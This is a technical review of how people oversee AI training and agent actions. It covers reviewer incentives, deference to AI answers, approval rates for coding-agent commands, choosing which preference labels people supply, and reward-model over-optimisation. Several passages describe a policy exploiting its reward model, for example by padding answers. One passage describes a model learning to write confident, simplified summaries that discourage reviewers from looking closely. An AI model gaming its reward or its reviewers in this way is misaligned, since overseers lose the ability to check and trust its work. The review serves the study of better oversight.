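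The paper is inconsistent about this cost. It describes a fixed cost per sentinel, but the main budget formula includes that amount only once, multiplied by the sentinel rate. The pseudocode counts it for every label but leaves the bonuses out of the budget. If the simulations followed the pseudocode, they overstate the savings.

The developer also has to make sentinels look like ordinary tasks. One way is to alter the AI's answer, which is easy to do in large numbers but can produce errors the AI would never make. If the task is to estimate a number, a careful reviewer might reasonably accept a slightly altered answer, while a large change is obvious. The other way is to reuse past mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited, and because somebody caught each one, they can't test reviewers on the kinds of error that everyone misses.

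If reviewers can recognize some sentinels, the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. Its strength depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary task is a sentinel. If that estimate is 80% of the true rate, effort in the running example drops from 0.8 to 0.64. If reviewers can identify every sentinel before doing any work, they have no reason to check the other tasks. Yin and colleagues argue that this is unlikely when the only way to spot a sentinel is to check the AI's answer, which is the work the bonus is meant to encourage. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into finding a mistake, so even a planted mistake that is easy to fix can make people read carefully.

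### People who check and still agree

The model attributes missed errors to a lack of effort. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people spent considerable time on each question and still tended to accept the AI's answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and in both studies it was right 75% of the time. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

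In the first study, 192 people from the recruitment platform Prolific answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a probability before any contact with the AI. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone chatted freely with GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. They spent about seven minutes per question and earned £18.16 for the session.

The chat raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's 75%. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone ended up right although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI itself switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the person got the AI to contradict itself,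 pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers through Upwork and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. They recorded their screens and earned $17.50 per question. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate, meant to help them test GPT-4's answer.

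| What people worked with | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Study 1: chat with the AI | 69% |
| Study 1: arguments for both answers, then chat | 73% |
| Study 2: the AI's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Study 2: the same, plus suggested questions | 73% |
| Study 2: online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| The AI alone, in both studies | 75% |

The suggested questions didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer during their research, even when it was wrong. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, since someone who finds support for one of the AI's claims may take it as support for its conclusion. But the questions they were researching were hard, and a person who had never seen the AI's answer might also have become more confident in the wrong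 option.

The ten people who never saw the AI's answer are the best available comparison, although the researchers didn't assign them at random. Their average accuracy was about the same as the other groups', but individual scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4–6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two scored 50% and 58%. This difference matters for oversight because a reviewer who follows the AI to 74% accuracy repeats most of its errors, while one who reaches 73% independently may be right where the AI is wrong.

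The last 39 freelancers could earn another 15 dollars for each correct answer, but their confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose. By the reasoning in the payment example, this bonus was weaker than it looks, because following the AI every time earned 11.25 dollars per question on average. Flawless research could add only 3.75 dollars for 20 minutes of work. A bonus in the first study had no significant effect either, but it depended on whether an AI that imitated the participant's questioning became more accurate.

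Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On the factual questions, participants who sent more than one message were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the AI's answer to everything else. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything its reviewers know.

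### What a high approval rate can show

AI agents that write and run code ask the user's permission before many actions, so users regularly have requests to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated check.

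A high approval rate doesn't prove that human reviewers are careless, because it measures only how often they object, not whether they object to the right requests. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Automated reviewers don't get tired, yet OpenAI says the one in its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

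A planted test is much more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on real projects, but that probably doesn't fully explain the 86% failure rate. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so part of this decline could reflect differences between short and long sessions.

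The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have approved in advance. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python", which can cover almost anything. People who approve fewer steps can still pay attention. According to Blockchain News, a study by Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 20% of sessions and 5% of turns for new users.

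Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with an AI agent erodes people's ability to review what it does. The user is trying to finish a task and oversee the agent at the same time, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People start taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, they also get less practice at the task and become worse at spotting mistakes in it. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and some of the evidence it cites on skill loss is early or self-reported.

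For training, the most important point in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, a model trained on their approvals learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. The paper presents this feedback loop as a risk and doesn't measure it.

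### How well the remedies are supported

Hiding the AI's verdict has the best experimental support. In the fact-checking study, showing inexperienced raters the AI's evidence without its verdict worked better than showing both. The results from the ten unassisted freelancers also suggest that people can do well without seeing an answer first. But a person who approves an agent's command has to see the command, and Recchia and colleagues warn that reviewers may guess what a model has claimed even when nobody tells them.

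Asking reviewers to answer before they see the verdict is a common proposal, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' two studies gave an initial judgement, but this was not enough to prevent deference in either study. No group skipped this step, so deference might have been worse without it. A recorded first answer also gives the developer a judgement that the AI hasn't influenced. That is valuable only if people can do the task unaided, and in the first study their initial answers were barely better than guesses.

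Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers arguments for both answers helps. It made people in the first study more accurate where the AI was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Opposing arguments made no clear difference to the fact-checkers.

Developers have made the most progress on reducing the number of requests. OpenAI says that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer. Claude Code's automated reviewer turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which suggests that shorter runs of requests would help, but even the early rate was low. What people review may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans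 the agent shows them but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers, since some rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Planted cases are a good way to measure attention, but none of these studies tested whether telling reviewers which ones they missed makes them more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed case to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure instead of reviewing well. The support for rotating reviewers between tasks is weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues argue for it from research on fatigue, and Anthropic's figures are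 consistent with it, but neither source compares reviewers who rotate with reviewers who don't.

No experiment here tests a real power to overrule the AI, but the payment example shows why that power matters. Suppose a reviewer notices an error without effort, and correcting it earns 1 dollar but requires a written justification that takes ten minutes. If the reviewer's time is worth 20 cents a minute, the justification costs 2 dollars, so the reviewer loses 1 dollar by correcting the error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. People who use a coding agent for their own work do benefit from approval, because every refusal delays their project. In a training pipeline, the developer can check whether a reviewer's correction changes the label and whether the reviewer is paid for the extra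 time.

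## Choosing which training comparisons people label

The cost rule doesn't account for how a person's label improves the reward model's scoring of other cases. This is the main benefit of a training label, since one correction can change the model's scores for thousands of answers that no person will read. The best comparison to send to a person is the one whose label would improve the reward model most, which may not be the one the AI judge is most likely to have got wrong.

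Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of summaries and gets 600 wrong. It makes 300 of these mistakes because it prefers summaries that add a plausible detail missing from the original post. The other 300 have nothing in common. If a person corrects 30 of the unrelated mistakes, the dataset has 30 fewer wrong labels. Correcting 30 of the related ones may also teach the reward model to penalise invented details, so that it gets most of the other 270 pairs right.

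Let $D$ be the labels collected so far, and $\text{Err}(D)$ the error rate on future cases of a reward model trained on them. The value of a label for pair $i$ is

$$V(i) = \text{Err}(D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\text{Err}(D \cup \{(i,y)\})\big]$$

where $y$ is the label a person might give and $\mathbb{E}_y$ averages over the possible answers. The value can be negative if the person is likely to mislabel the pair. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would mean retraining the model for every candidate label and already knowing the right answers. Active learning, the study of how to choose a model's training examples, therefore relies on cheaper substitutes, such as the reward model's uncertainty or the margin between its two scores.

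### How RLTHF chooses

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose pairs by their margins. (This is a third team with a first author called Xu.) The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method starts from a fixed set of answer pairs:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model learns from those labels.
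3. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one, and ranks the pairs by this margin.
4. The developer flips the labels with the most negative margins and sends people the pairs just above them.
5. The next training set combines several copies of each human-labelled pair with the AI-labelled pairs that have high margins.
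6. A new reward model learns from that set, and the process repeats from step 3.

A reward model can find errors in the labels it learned from because it mostly learns patterns that many labels share. A negative margin means that the model gives a higher score to the answer its training label rejected, often because that label conflicts with many others.

Here is an example with 12 pairs, a back-off ratio of 60% and an amplification ratio of 4.

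| Pairs | Margins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5.0, 4.2, 3.1, 2.0 | AI label kept |
| 5–6 | 1.7, 1.4 | AI label kept |
| 7–9 | 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 | left out of the next training set |
| 10–11 | −0.6, −1.5 | a person labels them, four copies each |
| 12 | −2.6 | label flipped |

The margins fall steeply at the top of the ranking and level off at pair 4, the elbow. They start to fall steeply again at pair 9, the knee. Both boundaries are rough. AI labels above the elbow are mostly right, and those below the knee are the least reliable.

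The reflection point is where the margin is the negative of the margin at the elbow, which is −2.0 here. Below it, the reward model scores the rejected answer so far above the chosen one that the method flips the label without asking anyone. People start at the reflection point and work back towards the knee, so they label pairs 11 and 10.

The back-off ratio controls how many AI labels above the knee the developer leaves out. If the ratio applies to the stretch between elbow and knee, 60% removes three of the five pairs there. The amplification ratio is the number of copies of each human-labelled pair. The next reward model therefore trains on six AI-labelled pairs and eight copies of human-labelled ones. Xu and colleagues don't list flipped pairs as part of the new training set, so it is unclear whether pair 12 is included. The new model then scores all 12 pairs again, so people get a different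 selection in the next round.

In the main experiments, the researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. Each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The back-off ratio was 60% for three rounds and then fell in steps to 10%, because cleaner labels made it safer to keep more of them. The researchers then used the last reward model to relabel the full dataset.

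Like other rules that send people only doubtful cases, this ranking misses confident errors. If the AI makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it and gives the mislabelled pairs high margins. In the summary example, this could happen with the 300 related errors, which are the ones most worth correcting. Before the first round, RLTHF has people check some high-margin pairs, amounting to fewer than 0.1% of the data. That would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task. But if a bias affected 2% of the high-margin pairs, a check of 160 would find about three examples, which would be easy to dismiss.

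### Large gains from few labels

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF contains 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o supplied the first labels. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the data, about 9,700 pairs, raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7%, about 6,500 pairs, raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Reward models trained on the relabelled full datasets did slightly better, at 91.8% and 89.6%.

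If GPT-4o mislabels about a quarter of the pairs, replacing a random 6% of its labels with human ones corrects only about 1.5% of the dataset. Even if every human label corrected a mistake, that would directly fix only 6%. The reward model gained almost 15 points, so most of the improvement must have come from what it learned about other pairs.

The researchers compared this with adding the same number of human labels to random pairs. When people labeled 6% of the pairs, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random labels therefore gained only about one point on HH-RLHF. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that pooling human and AI labels didn't help.

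But the targeting may help much less than this comparison suggests. The researchers also ran five rounds without parts of the method, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini. The table shows the reward model's accuracy.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no extra copies or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
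| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the process achieved almost nothing, and accuracy on HH-RLHF fell to 73.5% at one point. Targeted human labels also achieved almost nothing when the developer simply mixed them with the AI labels. The random baseline, as Xu and colleagues describe it, mixes human labels with all the AI labels in the same way. The comparison therefore changes both which pairs people label and how much weight their labels get. A fairer test would also copy the random labels four times and remove the doubtful AI labels from the baseline. The researchers don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much of the 15.9-fold advantage comes from choosing the right pairs.

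Other settings mattered less. Repeated rounds beat a single large batch by up to 4.2 points, but splitting the same number of labels into smaller batches brought no clear benefit. The researchers suggest two batches, which is convenient for teams that have to schedule labelers.

### What counted as a human label

When the method requested a human label, the researchers looked it up in the dataset instead of asking a person. According to an appendix, they had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped those that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Every experiment treated the resulting labels as the truth.

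After this step, every "human" label agrees with that one reward model. RLTHF was in effect learning to imitate another reward model, which labels similar pairs more consistently than people do. If the researchers flipped test labels at the same rate, and the final model's errors on HH-RLHF were spread evenly across flipped and unflipped labels, its 91.8% accuracy would mean about 71% agreement with the annotators' original choices. The gain over GPT-4o's labels would also be half as large.

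Xu and colleagues explain that annotators' mistakes tend to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so without the flipping the method would pick up many wrong labels and spread them through later rounds. Xu and colleagues also argue that people with far fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible for errors caused by fatigue, but a smaller workload wouldn't help with pairs on which careful people disagree. Testing the method with the original labels would also be useful, because a developer who hires live annotators will get some wrong answers.

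To justify the flipping, the researchers trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's answers from before and after preference training. The table shows the share of comparisons each trained policy won.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
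| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as first given | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The flipped labels produced better policies than the originals, but the policies were judged only by another language model. RLTHF's lead over the full set of flipped labels is 2.4 and 2.1 points, about twice the standard error with 4,000 test prompts, before counting variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to cleaner data, since the final reward model relabels everything consistently.

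The 6–7% figure is evidence that a reward model can recover most of a consistent set of preferences from few labels. It doesn't measure how much human work the method would save, because getting the "human" answers for this experiment took every original label in both datasets.

### Predicting where human labels help

A negative margin suggests that the AI's label is wrong, but it is little help in predicting whether a human label would improve the reward model. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, October 2024) had already tried to predict that improvement directly. The researchers built a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both people and a language model. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the human and AI labels and measured each one's performance on a benchmark. They then trained another model to predict this performance from the kinds of pairs that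 had human labels, and used a routing rule to choose the mixture with the best predicted performance.

The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than all-human or all-AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. This fits the cost rule, since people and AI can both label the easiest prompts fairly well, and people may be unreliable on the hardest. The human labels came from real people but were collected in advance, and the selection was again simulated. The approach comes closer to estimating $V(i)$ than RLTHF does, but the developer first needs human labels for a whole dataset, and has to assume that the same kinds of prompt will benefit from human labels in the next one.

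Human labels can also improve the AI labeller. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labels agreed with trusted human labels more often when people helped curate them, and even more often when the developers added retrieved examples.

### Choosing which two answers to compare

RLTHF and *Hybrid Preferences* start with fixed pairs of answers, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chooses which answers to pair. For each prompt, 30 open models, from very small to very large, each write an answer. A small ensemble of reward models estimates a score for every answer, with upper and lower bounds. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers, an evaluator says which is better, and the ensemble learns from the result before the next batch.

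The rules can pick very different pairs. Suppose answer A has a score between 1.5 and 2.5, B between 0.3 and 3.3, and C between −1.4 and −0.6. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. This is A and B, because the probability that A beats B could be anywhere from 14% to 90%. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, picks the pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow. This is B and C, because B could score 4.7 points higher than C. DeltaUCB picks this pair even though B is almost certain to win. The other new rule, DRTS, draws a random plausible score for each answer and pairs the highest with the lowest.

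All the labels came from a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Melikidze and colleagues used the labelled pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

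| How the rule chose the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably good (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Probable best and worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large and a small Qwen 3 model, no label (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Training on the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse policy than training on random ones, while pairs with a large gap produced a much better one. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, so the lead may partly reflect how that model scores answers. Both methods reduce only the number of labels, because the researchers still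 generated and scored all 30 answers to every prompt in advance, about 1.8 million answers for 60,000 prompts.

DeltaQwen collects no labels and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, yet it produced the best policy with DPO. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use human labels well, because if the most useful pairs for DPO are those with an obvious winner, a person's verdict adds little to them. But DeltaQwen's reward model was far worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policies did much worse with two other training algorithms, which suggests that the pairs also need variety, even when large gaps in quality are easy to get.

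### When targeting beats random choice

The strongest argument for targeting labels comes from work on reward models. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that a label is most useful when the reward model's estimates leave open which answer is better. If the model's interval for the margin between two answers runs from 1 to 5, the size of the margin is uncertain, but the same answer wins throughout. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 1, either answer could be better, and a label could settle the question. Their rule selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

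Even in a simple case, targeting can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated kinds of comparison, all with a true margin of 1 except one near-tie with a margin of $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed to identify a winner grows with the inverse square of the margin. A method that spreads labels almost evenly needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it gives every kind as many labels as the near-tie requires. The targeted rule stops labeling each kind once its winner is identified, so it needs only about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 15 kinds and a near-tie margin of 0.1, that is 1,500 labels compared with 115, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

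Zhao and Jun tested the rule on existing human labels from Anthropic's dataset. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model and repeated the experiment 50 times. The layer predicted held-out labels more accurately when their rule chose the training comparisons than when they were chosen at random or by four other methods. This is the clearest evidence here that targeted selection can beat random selection with labels from people.

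Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins, a common and simpler rule, did less well, starting slowly on the Anthropic data and catching up later. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it did worse than every other method, including random selection. The hard pairs were all variations on the same question, and most of the labels went to them, which gave little information about the rest. Christiano and colleagues' selection by disagreement had also hurt performance on some tasks.

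Random choice is much more competitive when a policy is trained on its own newly generated answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first selects the prompts where the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest margin. The labels came from reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. When GPT-5 was both labeller and final judge, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the policy trained on selected pairs. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it.

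The rule seemed to help when training was unstable. With a small Gemma model and two of the reward models, randomly chosen pairs caused large average losses in general ability, while pairs chosen by the rule caused almost none. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may prevent such collapses. I doubt it, because on a different dataset with a Llama model, the rule's pairs led to a large average loss and random pairs did not. Each setting had only three runs, so one collapse can produce a large average loss.

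Choosing comparisons with large margins helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, probably because their pools of answers differed. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues had only one policy's answers to each prompt. Those answers are probably much more alike, so it matters less which ones a selection rule picks. The pool in ordinary training seems closer to the one Oh and colleagues used, which weakens the case for an elaborate rule there.

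### Near-ties and wrong labels

A selection rule based on margins doesn't distinguish comparisons where the reward model lacks knowledge from those where people's opinions are divided. In the second case, one person's label may well contradict the majority, and an amplification ratio of 4 puts four copies of that label into training.

Identifying the better of two nearly tied answers also matters less than the theory implies. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly predicted winner as an equally serious mistake. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.1 means that people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a policy that learns to write the other answer is almost as good.

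*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports experiments that used DPO to train policies on random sets of 5,000 pairs at different levels of difficulty. Pairs with larger score gaps produced better policies, while pairs with small gaps gave a weak training signal. The paper nevertheless argues against discarding the difficult pairs, because they can still be informative if the training method handles them differently. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that the hardest pairs are too hard for a given model to learn. Training worked best on the easiest 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters and on the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. A pair that is too hard for a small model may therefore be worth labelling for a larger one.

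A developer can cheaply check whether a rule is selecting near-ties by asking a second person to label some of the selected pairs. Two people agree about 82% of the time when opinion splits 90 to 10, but only 52% of the time when it splits 60 to 40. If agreement on the selected pairs is close to 50%, the developer would probably learn more from labels on random pairs. The developer can also use a random sample to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong overall, whereas a set of pairs chosen for difficulty would overstate its error rate.

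## Pausing training for fresh human feedback

Even well-chosen labels go out of date as training changes the policy. The developer can pause the run, ask people to judge the policy's new answers, update the reward model and continue. If the pauses are too rare, the policy learns the reward model's mistakes, but too many pauses use up the experts' time.

### Rising scores and falling quality

In over-optimisation, a policy's scores from the reward model keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in the labelled comparisons. The reward model learns to favour length, and at first the policy improves by writing more complete answers. Later it writes answers far longer than any in the labelled data. The extra length is now padding, but the reward model still rewards it.

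*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for tracking quality throughout training, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored those policies.

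They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy favours answers that were once unlikely. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed the curve

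$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.45 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the peak is at $d\approx 7.4$, which corresponds to a divergence of about 55. The gold score has risen by 1.1 standard deviations at that point. At a divergence of about 400, the gain has disappeared.

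More labels raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. DPO skips the reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements.

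### How far one set of labels can go

A developer could try to avoid pauses by collecting many more labels before training, but the returns are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ is larger than about $\log M$, further training has little left to gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$. That supports twice the divergence but raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and did not include a full reinforcement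 learning run.

The proof assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality. This holds for labels collected before training, but not for fresh labels on a partly trained policy's answers, because training has already moved the policy towards answers that scored well. Fresh labels can therefore achieve more than the formula allows for the same number of old ones.

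Gao and colleagues' curve implies that, as a rough estimate, the final gain increases by $\beta d\log k$ if the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. In the example above, two stages instead of one add 0.77 standard deviations, and four stages add 1.54. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

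Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds with another reward model as the labeller and a small policy of 410 million parameters. After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. With four rounds it stayed positive, although most methods improved little after the third. The best results came from training each reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarting from the original policy each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover, so a developer who doesn't restart has to pause before the policy is badly over-optimised.

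### Short stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tested pauses on two tasks that call for expert judgement. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. The expert critiqued each output and scored it from 0 to 100. During training, a cheaper grader built from the same model as the policy supplied the reward.

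The main measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

$S$ is the trained policy's average expert score, and $S_{\text{direct}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's grades. Direct training raised scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. Training for longer made the outputs repeat a few patterns, so Ye and Benton chose the stopping point by hand. A result of 100% therefore means that the policy matched the score from that run, which may not be the highest possible.

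As a baseline, the researchers gave the cheap grader the expert's grading prompt and never updated it. This recovered 8% of the gap (about 3 points) for the stories and 39% (about 7 points) for the plans. Even the baseline needed some expert grades, which they used to check the policy every 50–100 steps and keep the last version before quality fell.

### Revising the grading prompt

The first way to update the grader leaves its internal settings alone and changes only its instructions. For the stories, the procedure was:

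1. The policy writes fresh stories, and the expert grades them.
2. The expert gets ten graded stories, along with the cheap grader's verdicts on them, and writes a rubric to bring those verdicts closer to its own. It writes 20 such rubrics.
3. The developer tests every rubric on 800 graded stories and keeps the three that agree best with the expert. Their average score becomes the reward.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps.
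5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average hasn't fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last check, the policy trains for another 50 steps. If it has, the process returns to step 1.

This recovered up to 35% of the gap for the stories with about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used. Revisions after the first added little. For the plans, a similar procedure also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer gradings than direct training. But the baseline had reached 39% without any revisions, so revising the prompt gave Haiku no advantage.

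Most of the gradings were used to test rubrics and check the policy. A rubric needs ten graded examples, while comparing the candidates takes 800 and each check takes 100. Four full comparisons alone would need more than 3,000 gradings, so the run must have reused some earlier ones, which the procedure stores for this purpose. The comparisons were worthwhile because rubrics varied a lot in how well they matched the expert, even when they came from the same examples.

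At 64 stories per step, the policy wrote 3,200 stories in 50 steps, and the expert graded the equivalent of only 3% of them. The stopping rule is also ambiguous about which standard deviation to use. If it means the uncertainty in the difference between two checks, a policy of constant quality would trigger a needless revision about one time in six. If it means the spread of individual scores, quality could fall by several points before anyone stopped the run.

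### Retraining the grader

The second method fine-tunes the grader to reproduce the expert's full written gradings. It starts with a large batch of gradings of the untrained policy's outputs, because a small batch made the grader agree less with the expert. Training then pauses at fixed intervals so the expert can grade fresh outputs. The grader learns from those gradings, and the policy's training resumes where it stopped.

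| Task | First batch | Each update | Steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |

For the stories, Ye and Benton report recovering about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, they recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The two smaller story settings fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which better technical settings might prevent.

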